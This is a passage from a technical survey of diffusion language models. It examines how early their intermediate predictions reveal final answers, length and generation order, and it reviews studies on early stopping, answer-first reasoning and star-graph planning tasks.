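In one example, the model predicted the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but predicted 2 at step 64. Wang and colleagues call this temporal oscillation and describe the correct answer as overwritten. The 25 was only a prediction, though, and it stopped being the most likely one as the sampler added other tokens.

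Longer answers reduced the loss on some benchmarks. With 512 tokens, it fell to 2.1 points on GSM8K but was still 11.4 on MATH500. These figures understate how often answers change, because they leave out runs that moved from one wrong answer to another and runs that lost the correct answer but recovered it. But a model that produces several answers will sometimes produce the correct one by chance, so losing a correct answer does not always mean the model had worked it out.

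On SVAMP, about 39% of the predictions were already correct at step 1, compared with about 4% on MATH500. Accuracy on SVAMP then fell between steps 3 and 20 before it recovered, so later predictions are not always more accurate, even on easy problems.

To measure how much the answers vary within a run, Wang and colleagues group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, which they call temporal semantic entropy:

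$$\mathrm{TSE} = -\sum_{C} P(C)\log P(C),$$

where $P(C)$ is the total probability weight of the answers in group $C$. If the answer is 25 at every step, the result is zero. If two answers share the weight equally, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The measure ignores order, so a run that switches once from 18 to 20 in the middle scores the same as one that alternates between them throughout. Runs that ended correctly had lower values on average, which makes stability a useful sign of correctness. But an observer can calculate the value for a complete run only once the run is over.

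Wang and colleagues also tried to recover lost answers by taking a weighted vote over the answers from all steps. In a run of $T$ steps, the answer from step $k$ gets the weight $e^{5(k-1)/T}$, so the last of 64 steps counts over 100 times as much as the first. This raised LLaDA's accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across the four benchmarks and three answer lengths. The largest gain was on Countdown with 128 tokens, from 20.3% to 25.0%. Weighting all steps equally often lowered accuracy, for example from 76.3% to 73.4% on GSM8K with 256 tokens.

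These gains are a small part of what was possible. On GSM8K with 128 tokens, voting added 1.6 points, whereas picking the correct answer whenever it appeared would have added 12. A run therefore often includes the correct answer with little to distinguish it from the others. Voting also needs the correct answer to appear fairly often. On Sudoku, where less than 5% of the intermediate answers were correct, voting lowered accuracy from 5.5% to 2.8% in the longest setting.

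How early answers settle depends partly on training. Wang and colleagues rewarded LLaDA for low temporal semantic entropy but not for correct answers. The entropy fell on all the benchmarks and accuracy on Countdown rose by an average of 24.7 points, though some correct answers still disappeared before generation ended.

### How accurate a run is if it stops early

A more direct test is to stop runs at different points and score them all. Mohamed and colleagues do this with SchED, which works like Prophet but averages the confidence gap over the whole response and lowers its threshold smoothly. They tried several schedules, some of which stop runs much earlier than others. The table shows results for the version of Dream trained to follow instructions, on GSM8K with 256 steps. The stopping points are calculated from the reported speed-ups.

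| Average stopping point | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 27% of the run | 33.0% |
| 34% | 43.7% |
| 44% | 71.3% |
| 48% | 80.2% |
| No early stop | 79.9% |

Mohamed and colleagues did not select runs by their outcome, so their figures are better suited to judging a draft than the hit rates are. Their figures suggest that Dream typically has a usable answer by about the middle of the run, but often not after a third of it. The stopping points are averages, and runs on easy problems stop earlier than runs on hard ones. Some early errors may also be mismatched tokens caused by filling so many positions at once.

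Kohut and colleagues come closest to testing whether an early answer stands. Their method, JoT, fills each position as soon as its top candidate is a set number of times as probable as the runner-up, and it lowers this threshold next to tokens already in place. They ran Dream on 500 GSM8K problems with and without JoT.

| | Required ratio of 90 | Required ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 5.69 times | 7.65 times |
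| Accuracy (83.2% in full runs) | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| Reported agreement with full runs | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Wrong in the full run, correct with JoT | 5.2% | 3.0% |

The agreement figures may overstate how often the answers were identical. With the stricter ratio, JoT corrected 26 answers, and its reported accuracy implies that it also changed 37 correct answers to wrong ones. These changes account for all 63 disagreements. Another 58 problems were wrong both times, so either JoT reproduced the same wrong answer every time, or Kohut and colleagues counted two different wrong answers as agreement. The true share of identical answers is therefore between 75.8% and 87.4%.

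Even this does not test forecasting alone, because JoT changes the canvas during the run. A different answer may come from the early tokens themselves rather than from an unreliable prediction. Dream also sampled its tokens with a little randomness in these experiments, so even two full runs would probably disagree on some problems.

Kohut and colleagues offer an explanation of why high ratios are fairly safe. If the probabilities are calibrated, nobody can predict whether they will rise or fall as more tokens appear, just as nobody can expect to profit from a fair bet. At a ratio of 90 to 1, the runner-up has at most 1/91 of the probability that the two candidates share. To overtake the leader it has to reach one half, about 45 times as much, and in a fair game the chance of that is at most 1 in 45. In general, for a ratio of $\tau$,

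$$P(\text{runner-up overtakes}) \le \frac{2}{1+\tau},$$

provided that the correct token is one of the two. Over 256 positions, that allows up to 5.6 reversals per text, and one reversed digit is enough to spoil a calculation. The bound also depends on calibration, which samplers that choose positions by confidence can distort. Kohut and colleagues suspect that poor calibration explains the few errors that remain at very high ratios.

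### Which tokens settle early

Kohut and colleagues plotted two GSM8K runs in which the first tokens to become certain were obvious ones that repeat or continue the context. The reasoning tokens became certain later. Li and colleagues found that most tokens in LLaDA's written reasoning changed several times before the sampler kept them, while the answer tokens changed less often and became stable earlier. An answer can therefore be stable while part of the reasoning before it is still masked. The two findings are compatible because Kohut and colleagues plotted average confidence without separating the answer from the reasoning.

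The errors that JoT introduced show why the number of settled tokens doesn't reliably indicate whether an answer is settled. In a problem that required halving 32 ounces, JoT wrote "× 2" too early instead of "/2", and the later steps, consistent with that error, gave 64. Another problem required dividing 110 coins so that there were 30 more gold than silver ones. JoT correctly found 40 silver coins but gave that as the answer, whereas the full run went on to find 70 gold coins. Most of the text was fine in both cases, but one early token or one missing step changed the result. Both kinds of error also occur in full runs.

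Problems on which many tokens settle early tend to be easy. When Kohut and colleagues sorted the 500 runs by speed-up at the stricter ratio, the error rate was 30% in the slowest fifth and 7% in the fastest. An observer can therefore trust an early answer more if the rest of the text is also settling quickly.

How early a model can stop also depends on its training and the type of task. With one of SchED's cautious schedules, the instruction-trained version of Dream stopped 2.1 times sooner than normal on GSM8K, while the version without that training sped up by only 6%. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the instruction-trained version stopped after about 8 of 128 steps without losing accuracy. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the answer options in the prompt, which let the model become confident sooner. The way SchED measures confidence may also contribute.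 It averages over the whole response, so if a short answer leaves most of the canvas to end-of-text tokens, the average can be high because the model is certain where the text ends.

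## Whether length and structure settle before wording

Image diffusion models settle a picture's layout before its details, so diffusion language models might similarly settle length and structure before wording. If a model predicts with high confidence where its text will end while most of the words are still undecided, its intermediate state already contains part of an outline.

### Layout in image models

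Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates pictures from written prompts. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They matched each feature with the objects that tended to appear where it was active, then used the features to predict the positions of objects in pictures from 5,000 new prompts.

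The rough layout was readable in the first of 50 steps, when the model's own prediction of the picture showed nothing recognisable. The predicted and actual regions had an intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) of about 0.26, which for two regions of equal size means sharing about 41% of their area. The layout predictions improved until about the middle of the run and then levelled off.

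Tinaz and colleagues also tried to change the pictures. They strengthened the features for an object, such as a dog, in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. In separate tests, they strengthened the features for a style, such as a cartoon look, across the whole picture.

| Stage of the edit | Object ended up in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Style edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
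| Early | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Late | 23% | 78% |

The style test was lenient because it counted any move towards the target on an automatic similarity score as a success, and the early style edits mostly rearranged the picture. In the position test, the early edits were ten times as strong as those in the middle, so some of the drop from 80% to 35% may come from the weaker push. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a system to answer questions about an image model's activations, and it could describe the content of the final image from early steps.

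The noise in image diffusion hides fine detail before it hides large shapes, so an image model can recover the large shapes first. The noise in text diffusion does not follow this order. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, every token in a training text is equally likely to be noise, whether it belongs to a heading or is a comma.

Randomness also enters at different points in image models and LLaDA. Each picture starts from its own random noise. The sampler that Tinaz and colleagues used adds no more noise in its standard form, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the picture. LLaDA has no starting noise, so its predictions at step 1 depend only on the prompt and the canvas size. They are the same in every run, so any outline they contain is an estimate from the prompt and can't reflect a choice made in a particular run.

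### Length

Length is the clearest early outline in text. In the photosynthesis example, DiffusionGemma's first predictions put the end of the answer within about five tokens of the right place. Engels and colleagues turn such predictions into an expected length. DiffusionGemma fills the space after its answer with end-of-text tokens, so the probability $p_k^{(i)}$ of that token at position $i$ in step $k$ is also the probability that the text ends before position $i$. On a canvas of $C$ positions, the expected length is

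$$\mathbb{E}_k[L] = \sum_{i=1}^{C}\left(1 - p_k^{(i)}\right).$$

Each position adds the probability that the text reaches it. The table shows an invented canvas with six positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the end-of-text token | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Probability that the text reaches this position | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

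The expected length is 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 3.5 tokens, and the calculation uses no information about the words.

Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences requested in the photosynthesis prompt and compared the expected length with the length of the finished answer. The expected length was close after one step and almost exact after three. But all these answers come from variants of a single prompt, and each variant states how many sentences to write, which is a strong clue to the length.

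Two studies of other models use many more prompts. Rossi, Cirò and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware*, ran LLaDA once on a large blank canvas to estimate where the answer would end. They then cut the canvas at that point and generated the answer in the shorter canvas. The table shows the results for cutting where the estimated probability that the text had ended reached 90%. The canvas sizes after the cut are calculated from their averages.

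| Benchmark | Canvas before the cut | Average canvas after the cut | Score on the full canvas | Score after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IfEval (following instructions) | 1,280 | 135 | 48.0% | 54.6% |
| GSM8K | 256 | 138 | 56.2% | 54.6% |
| HumanEval | 512 | 343 | 45.9% | 48.5% |
| LongFormQA (open questions) | 512 | 95 | 0.134 | 0.217 |

The differences on GSM8K and HumanEval were small enough to be due to chance. The LongFormQA score measures word overlap with a reference answer, which favours short texts. On IfEval, cutting up to 20% more made little difference, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. Lengths drawn at random from the estimates for the other benchmarks also gave worse results. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the estimates are specific to each prompt, but this comparison shows only that they suit the type of task. It doesn't show that the estimates are higher for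 maths problems that need longer solutions.

Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui (2026) come closer to testing this in *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models*, where they replaced each prompt's own length estimate with the average for its benchmark. On BBH, this lowered LLaDA's accuracy by 3.2 points and Dream's by 2.7. On GSM8K, the losses were 2.8 and 2.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.8 points each, and on the three other benchmarks they were smaller than their uncertainty. Because BBH combines many types of reasoning task, even its clear result may reflect the type of task more than the individual question. Both papers evaluate their length estimates mainly by task scores, which can show that an answer fits into the space but not that the model would otherwise have written an answer of that length.

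Unlike Engels and colleagues, Kobyzev and colleagues treat the end-of-text probability at each position as the chance that the text ends there if it has not already ended. Suppose a model gives the end-of-text token 10% at every position of a 256-token canvas. Engels and colleagues' formula gives an expected length of 230 tokens, while Kobyzev and colleagues' formula gives about 10. Engels and colleagues' formula suits a model that pads its canvas with end-of-text tokens, because an end-of-text token at position 200 may only mean that the text ended at position 50. The two formulas roughly agree when the probability jumps from near zero to near one, as it did in the photosynthesis answer.

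This double use of the token can also shorten the text itself. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) reports that padding with the end-of-text token inflates its probability, so instruction-tuned models stop too early on a larger canvas. If LLaDA's sampler keeps an end-of-text token too soon, the answer comes out short, and the early estimate of its length looks accurate because the sampler acted on it. Rossi and colleagues found that canvas size hardly changed LLaDA's first estimates, so the shortening may arise in later steps.

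*VoidPadding* (2026) gives padding its own token. After this change, ending LLaDA's runs at the end-of-text token improved accuracy and cut the number of passes by 63.8%. The same stopping rule slightly lowered the accuracy of the original LLaDA.

When a model fills a gap between two given pieces of text, its confidence also contains information about the length of the missing text. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) reports that average confidence in the first step peaks when the gap is as long as the missing text. Confidence also falls steadily as the gap grows, so the peak is a reliable guide to length only after correcting for this trend.

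### Code, likely words and shifted sentences

DiffusionGemma often writes code out of order. Engels and colleagues asked it for a Python function that returns the longest contiguous subarray of a list of integers. The predictions settled first on the function name and the markers around the code block, then on the main loop. The tracking variables and comments came last, although they appear before the loop in the finished code. Engels and colleagues show only this example and say the pattern recurs across many code prompts, but they don't give a count.

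Difficulty, rather than planning, may explain why the frame of a function and a standard loop settle before a comment. The frame and loop are easy to predict from the request, while a comment could be worded in many ways, and the sampler keeps the most certain tokens first. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that masked diffusion models also tend to fill in the easier blanks of a Sudoku first, although a Sudoku has no outline to write before the details.

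Intermediate states can show that a word is likely to appear before they show where. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. In their example, a model was asked for a function that classifies sequences of balanced brackets, and the word "bracket" had some probability at a cluster of neighbouring positions in the function's description before it settled into its final places. Line breaks showed the same pattern over a wider stretch. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, their sum over the cluster is the expected number of times the word will appear there. For example, a word with 25% probability at each of four neighbouring positions should appear once on average, although it may not be the top prediction at any of them.

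Engels and colleagues say smearing is frequent for punctuation and keywords, but again give no count. They saw none when they asked the model to continue a Collatz sequence, in which an even number is followed by half its value and an odd number by three times its value plus one. The model could not guess more than one number ahead there. This fits the idea that smearing occurs with words that are likely whatever the exact text turns out to be, such as "bracket", which follows from the request.

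The same uncertainty can affect a whole sentence. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer first. At step 4, the predictions were a roughly even mixture of two versions of the sentence, one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and one with a single-digit answer. Each digit takes one position, so every word after the answer was one position further left in the single-digit version. The table illustrates this with invented wording.

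| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit version | There | are | 1 | 2 | square | numbers |
| Single-digit version | There | are | 9 | square | numbers | between |

In this example, "square" is a candidate at both position 4 and position 5, so reading the top prediction at each position in order could repeat the word. One step later, the model's predictions had settled on a single digit and the mixture disappeared. Engels and colleagues call this sequence smearing and show it for this one prompt. They looked for cases where the two versions differed in meaning throughout and found no convincing one. Here the versions differed in the number, but most of the sentence was the same text at different positions.

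Spacing that settles early can also hinder later changes. The model later corrected its answer to this question, but in other cases Engels and colleagues saw wrong answers remain, often when a correction would have shifted the words after it. Similarly, objects in the image model could no longer move by the middle of the run.

### The order in which DiffusionGemma keeps tokens

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured order across many more runs. They used 20 prompts of each of six kinds: maths problems, code completion, code writing, short factual questions, open-ended instructions and requests for JSON output. They ran each prompt five times with different random seeds, which gave 600 generations. They recorded the step at which DiffusionGemma's sampler first kept a token at each position, and the entropy of the prediction there. They wrongly call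 DiffusionGemma a masked model, but this doesn't affect the recordings.

To summarise the order, they used Kendall's tau-b, which compares every pair of tokens in a text. If $A$ is the number of pairs in which the sampler kept the left token first, $B$ the number in which it kept the right one first, and $T$ the number in which it kept both in the same step, then

$$\tau_b = \frac{A - B}{\sqrt{(A+B)(A+B+T)}}.$$

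Strict left-to-right writing, one token at a time, scores 1, the reverse order scores −1, and a score near zero means no overall direction. Suppose the sampler keeps four tokens, listed from left to right, at steps 1, 1, 3 and 2. Four pairs of tokens are in left-to-right order, one is reversed and one is tied, so $\tau_b = 3/\sqrt{5 \times 6}$, or about 0.55.

The table gives the results. The shares of pairs in which the left or right token came first are approximate because they are calculated from the averages for each kind of prompt.

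| Kind of prompt | $\tau_b$ | Left token first | Same step | Right token first | Tokens kept per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.51 | 58% | 28% | 14% | 25.5 |
| Code completion | 0.43 | 41% | 49% | 10% | 23.0 |
| Code writing | 0.60 | 68% | 19% | 13% | 19.8 |
| Short facts | 0.46 | 41% | 50% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Open-ended | 0.50 | 68% | 11% | 21% | 12.6 |
| JSON | −0.04 | 13% | 72% | 15% | 8.5 |

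Code writing has the strongest left-to-right order of the six, which is surprising given the subarray function example. Both findings can hold because a main loop could settle before a few comments above it while most of the function still fills in from top to bottom. The score suggests that starting with the skeleton is an exception within a mostly left-to-right order.

JSON shows almost no direction (−0.044, 95% confidence interval from −0.086 to about zero). Asaria and colleagues' score uses only positions, and a random order would give the same result, so this is not evidence that the model writes the brackets and field names first and fills in the values afterwards. In 72% of the pairs, the sampler kept both tokens in the same step, so neither came first.

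Counting ties like these as left-to-right would make 85% of the JSON pairs seem in order, while counting them as out of order would make 87% seem scrambled. Tau-b avoids this choice, but ties still lower the highest possible score. With 28% of its pairs tied, a maths answer could score at most $\sqrt{0.72}$, or 0.85, even if no pair were reversed.

Asaria and colleagues compared the real scores with those of an artificial process that fills blocks of 16 tokens strictly from left to right. This process scored 0.94 to 0.96 on the four longer kinds of text. They attribute the much lower real scores mainly to ties. Their figures suggest otherwise for maths, where ties account for the drop from 0.96 to 0.85 and reversed pairs for the larger drop from 0.85 to 0.51. The comparison is not useful for short factual answers. These fill little more than one block, so the artificial process scored only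 0.41 on them, lower than the model itself.

Padding can distort the score much more. When Asaria and colleagues included the end-of-text tokens, $\tau_b$ was about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards, because the sampler keeps these tokens early and they are at the end of the canvas. Suppose an answer has 50 words on a canvas of 256 positions, and the sampler keeps all 206 end-of-text tokens in step 1 and then the words one by one from left to right. The score is 1 for the words alone but −0.47 for the whole canvas. Asaria and colleagues therefore excluded the padding from all their main results.

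The sampler also adds a little left-to-right order of its own because, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, it ranks positions with exactly equal entropy from left to right. This affects the result only if such a tie falls at the point where the sampler stops keeping tokens, which is probably rare.

Asaria and colleagues also counted 4,524 reversals, cases in which the sampler returned a kept position to noise. The count includes positions that may have got the same word back later. The average was 7.5 per run but the median was 2, so a minority of runs had very many. Of the 600 runs, 220 had no reversals. Their scores were similar, for example 0.58 instead of 0.51 on maths, so the reversals don't explain the overall order.

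### Certainty and correctness

Asaria and colleagues also tested whether low entropy when the model keeps a token is a sign of a correct answer. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.749 on maths (95% confidence interval 0.602 to 0.879) and 0.471 on facts (0.383 to 0.544). Every maths answer in the lowest-entropy third was correct, compared with 67% and 62% in the other two thirds. A wrong fact may be as easy to predict as a right one, which would explain the difference, but the evidence is limited because only nine factual answers were wrong.

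Combining all the kinds of prompt gave a misleading AUROC of 0.437, which would make certainty a slight sign of error. This happened because the kinds differ both in how often the model is right and in their usual entropy. The measure also summarises the entropies of a whole finished answer, so it provides little evidence about whether an observer could spot a mistake early.

The average entropy of a kept token was between 0.002 and 0.012, mostly because the sampler's limit of 0.1 applies to a sum over positions. If 25 tokens share that limit, each has about 0.004 on average. Asaria and colleagues describe the model as far more certain than the sampler requires because they compare the average for one token with the limit for the whole sum.

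### Outlines of content

An outline of the content would show which points or results a text will include, beyond what the prompt reveals. Probes for parts of speech and other features test for outlines in the hidden activations, but in the readable states the evidence for content is much weaker than for length and format. The closest example of a content outline is the main loop of the subarray function, which fixes the method before the comments exist. However, a programmer could guess that loop from the request, since standard problems often have standard loops.

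One of Asaria and colleagues' results is an indirect test of whether structure settles before wording. They divided each text into equal stretches and dated each stretch by the first token the sampler kept in it. On maths, $\tau_b$ between the stretches' positions and dates rose from 0.59 with stretches of 4 tokens to 0.91 with stretches of 64. The first token kept in a later part of the solution therefore tended to come after the first one kept in the part before it. If the model had first set down key words throughout the answer, every stretch would have received a token early and the stretches would have shown little order. The 0.91 figure is coarse because a canvas has only four stretches of 64 tokens.

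This is evidence against an outline on the canvas, but not against one among the provisional predictions. Running the same prompt several times with different random draws could test for an outline there. If the early predictions in one run matched that run's final text better than they matched the final texts of the other runs, they would contain something that the prompt alone does not determine. LLaDA's predictions at step 1 can't pass this test because they are identical in every run, but its later predictions could. Asaria and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt, which suits this test, but they recorded when the sampler kept each position and how certain the network was, not which words the network ranked highest before then.

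## Tests on tasks that need looking ahead

On ordinary prompts, it is hard to tell whether a model has outlined its text or just guessed well, because so much of the text's structure follows from the request. Tasks that require the result before the work that leads to it are a better test. A left-to-right model has to write the result before any of the work, while a diffusion model can leave the result blank and fill in the later text first, and a record of its steps shows whether it does.

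### The answer before the reasoning

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5-7B the same problems with two sets of instructions. One asked for the reasoning and then the answer, and the other asked for the answer first. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, while Qwen2.5-7B is a left-to-right model of similar size. The diffusion models wrote on a single canvas of 256 tokens, filling in the most certain token at each step.

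In the paper's summary figures, Qwen loses up to 67% of its accuracy when the answer comes first, Dream about 46% on GSM8K, and LLaDA at most 14%, though the detailed results show LLaDA losing 17% on one benchmark. Yu and colleagues present the losses as relative, but some look like percentage points. For example, LLaDA's loss on GSM8K appears as both 2% and 4%, which fits a drop of two points from a score of about 55%. The ranking of the three models is still clear. Yu and colleagues suspect that Dream kept some dependence on order from the left-to-right model it was built from.

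They also built ReasonOrderQA, a benchmark with adjustable difficulty. In each of its 1,000 problems, three or four numbers are hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42", and the model has to use them to calculate the result of a formula. In the answer-first version, the model has to give the answer, then its reasoning, then the numbers it found. The table shows LLaDA's answer-first results and the average step at which the last token of the answer was in place.

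| Level | Formula | Accuracy | Answer complete, most certain tokens first | Answer complete, forced left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X + Y + Z | over 95% | step 10 | step 10 |
| 2 | X + Y − Z | about 55% | step 13 | step 10 |
| 3 | (X + Y) × Z | about 35% | step 63 | step 12 |
| 4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | about 1% | step 203 | step 13 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that LLaDA reasons before it answers, even when the answer comes first in the text. However, the delay itself follows from low-confidence remasking, which leaves less probable tokens until later. The average probability of the answer tokens fell from about 0.99 at level 1 to about 0.55 at level 4. Longer answers also account for a small part of the delay. When LLaDA writes strictly left to right at one token per step, the completion step is the position of the answer's last token, so the rise from 10 to 13 means that the hardest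 answers are about three tokens longer.

At level 1 there is no delay. The answer is complete at step 10, when only about ten tokens, including the heading, have been written. LLaDA therefore adds three numbers correctly with almost none of the reasoning written. Its predictions for the list of numbers at the end of the text do not become reliable until step 87, long after their sum is on the canvas. The model may not have been able to predict where the list would go until then, as seemed to happen with answers on GSM8K.

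At level 4, only one of 109 answers was correct, so the delay did not help. At level 3, the correct answers were complete at about step 30 on average, which implies an average of about step 80 for the wrong ones. A late answer was a sign of difficulty, and these timings don't show that waiting improved any answer.

### How much the delay explains

Yu and colleagues also ran LLaDA with other rules for choosing which tokens to keep. These are the accuracies on ReasonOrderQA:

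| Model and order of writing | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15% |
| LLaDA, highest top probability first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17% |
| LLaDA, largest lead over the runner-up first | 74.7% | 60.0% | 20% |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy first | 60.4% | 54.5% | 10% |

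LLaDA loses far less than Qwen from answering first, even when it has to write left to right and so finishes the answer before any reasoning, as Qwen does. This suggests that delaying the answer isn't the main reason for LLaDA's stability. Random order, which doesn't hold back hard tokens in particular, also gives a slightly smaller relative loss than the standard rule. The standard rule beats left-to-right writing by 5 points when the reasoning comes first and by 10 points when the answer does, so only about 5 points of the benefit are specific to answering first.

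LLaDA's training may help explain the rest of the difference from Qwen. It masks tokens at random, so the model often has to predict an answer while much of the reasoning is hidden. LLaDA's score also has less room to fall, because it is 23 points below Qwen's when the reasoning comes first.

The effect breaks down in two situations. At level 2, accuracy stops improving at about 55% after step 20. By then the answer is already on the canvas, and LLaDA can't change it, whereas DiffusionGemma sometimes corrects an early answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that finding the numbers and combining them are about equally hard at this level, so nothing makes the sampler leave the answer until later. At level 3, where multiplication makes the answer clearly harder than the search, accuracy rises from about 25% at step 20 to 35% at the end. The effect also breaks down on a long canvas. LLaDA did better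 with 64 tokens than with 256, and Yu and colleagues suspect that it ranks tokens by difficulty less well when it predicts more of them at once.

The same sampler can also write the answer too early. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined GSM8K runs where the reasoning appears before the answer in the text. They found that the final answer was sometimes filled in before the reasoning above it. This happened more often with unrestricted decoding than with a sampler that could keep tokens only near the leftmost gap. On MATH-500, two versions of LLaDA filled most of a short canvas with reasoning that they wrote after the answer.

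Yeom and colleagues then tested the delay directly. In a task with four options, they reserved one position for the answer before generation began. On LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, delaying that position gave better results than delaying a reasoning token for the same time. Because they changed the timing themselves, this is better evidence that waiting can improve an answer than Yu and colleagues' step counts are.

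### A puzzle with one difficult move

Word problems leave open how much the model had to work out ahead of time. A star graph makes this exact. It has a centre and several arms, each a chain of numbered points. Here is a small invented one with 5 at the centre:

- 5 → 12 → 31
- 5 → 8 → 44
- 5 → 27 → 3

The model is given the six links in mixed order (8 → 44, 5 → 27, 12 → 31, 5 → 8, 27 → 3, 5 → 12) and has to write the route from 5 to 44. Three links lead away from 5, and none of them includes 44. To choose correctly, the model has to combine the links 5 → 8 and 8 → 44. If each arm had 20 points, counting the centre, it would have to combine 19 links before making its first move. Only one link leads into each point, so a model that starts at 44 and works back has no choices to make and needs to look up just one link at a time.

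In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained small models on this puzzle from scratch, some with masked diffusion and some left to right. Both kinds had the same basic network of about 21 million parameters and the same training settings, but the left-to-right models could use only earlier tokens and learned to predict the next one. Each model saw up to 50 million different puzzles, and a route counted as correct only if every point in it was right. Trainin and colleagues recorded how many puzzles a model needed before its accuracy stayed above 95% for ten checks in a row, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

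Both left-to-right and diffusion models could learn the task, contrary to earlier claims, which Trainin and colleagues recount, that left-to-right models can only guess at the junction. But as the graphs grew, the number of examples needed rose steeply for left-to-right models and slowly for diffusion models. Larger networks learned faster but did not close this gap.

The diffusion models wrote their routes backwards across 20,000 test puzzles at one token per step, filling in the positions next to the goal first and moving towards the start. Nobody had trained them to use this order. The sampler keeps the most certain tokens, and in a star graph the next point on the way back is always easy to determine.

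Three variants of the puzzle test whether this order accounts for the advantage.

| Variant | What the model must learn | Difference in examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Write the route from goal to start | One link at a time | Disappears |
| Write only the first move | The whole chain at once | Disappears |
| Write the route with the first move given | One link at a time | Disappears |

In the second variant, the diffusion models had no positions in which to write the way back, and they learned to choose the first move no faster than the left-to-right models did. Their advantage in the full puzzle therefore comes from using the canvas as working space rather than from looking ahead better within a pass.

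This also limits what an observer can infer from the early steps of a run. Trainin and colleagues let a trained model fill several positions per step in a star with two arms of 20 points.

| Positions filled per step | Average accuracy per position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% |
| 2 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 75.6% |
| 8 | 35.6% |

When the model filled eight positions per step, accuracy in the middle of the route fell to about 4%, compared with 2.6% for picking one of the graph's 39 points at random. The prompt determines the whole route before step 1, but the model's early predictions show only the parts near the text it already has.

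In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion models also reached about 100% on star graphs, but training was unstable, and some runs succeeded while others stagnated. The paper links this difference to whether the model happens to learn the backward route in a given run. Diffusion models are therefore not guaranteed to learn the method that Trainin and colleagues describe as natural for them.

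### Whether working backwards is a plan

This is arguably planning, since people often plan a journey by working backwards from the arrival time. The finished route is also correct from its first move, which is usually a sign that a writer knew where the text was going.

The model also adapts its method to the puzzle. Trainin and colleagues built a graph with a junction near each end, so working back from the goal was no longer easy, and gave the model a point in the middle of the correct route. The trained model started at that point and wrote outwards in both directions, so it had evidently learned more than to write backwards.

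But each move in these runs needs only one link, and no state before the end shows the whole route. Halfway through a route of 20 points, the canvas shows roughly the last ten. The model fills in the first move, the only real choice in the puzzle, near the end of the run. An observer would have good evidence about how the text ends but little about how it begins, the opposite of a left-to-right model.

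The hidden activations suggest the same thing. Trainin and colleagues measured how well the activations for the points in the prompt clustered by distance from the centre, and found considerably stronger clustering in the left-to-right models than in the diffusion models. The left-to-right models, which had to look ahead, built something like a map, while the diffusion models mostly kept track of the individual points. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models found a shortcut instead of learning to look ahead. They note, however, that when the diffusion model had to fill four or eight positions at once, it also tried some moves forwards from the start, which suggests that it had learned a little about the longer route, but not enough to get it right.

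"A sequence of easy moves in a well-chosen order" therefore describes these runs better than "a global plan". This matters in practice because a model that depends on writing the end first has trouble when it can't write there yet. Trainin and colleagues showed this by splitting a route of ten points into two blocks of five. In the first block, the model wrote from left to right. In the second, it started at the goal and worked mostly backwards. The prompt named the goal throughout, but in the first block the model had no room to write the route back from it. LLaDA has the same limitation with block decoding, as does DiffusionGemma when a text spans several canvases.

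The star graphs are also easier to solve from the end than from the start, which a model can exploit by writing backward. Trainin and colleagues say it is unclear whether diffusion would have an advantage on problems that are equally ambiguous from every direction, or on real tasks where nobody knows which end is easier.

### Full-size models on planning tasks

Trainin and colleagues tested whether the advantage extends to practical systems by comparing the diffusion models DiffusionGemma and Dream with the left-to-right models Gemma 4, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They used 2,976 Countdown problems, 100 Sudokus and 1,600 Trip Planning tasks, in which the model must plan visits to 3 to 10 cities using only the available direct flights. The diffusion models did better on Countdown and Sudoku, and DiffusionGemma was the strongest of the five.

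Trip Planning was the exception: Dream stayed competitive, but DiffusionGemma scored far below the other models. Trainin and colleagues attribute much of its low score to its answer format, which their scoring program could not parse. The score is therefore poor evidence that DiffusionGemma plans badly, but the benchmark doesn't support the general claim either.

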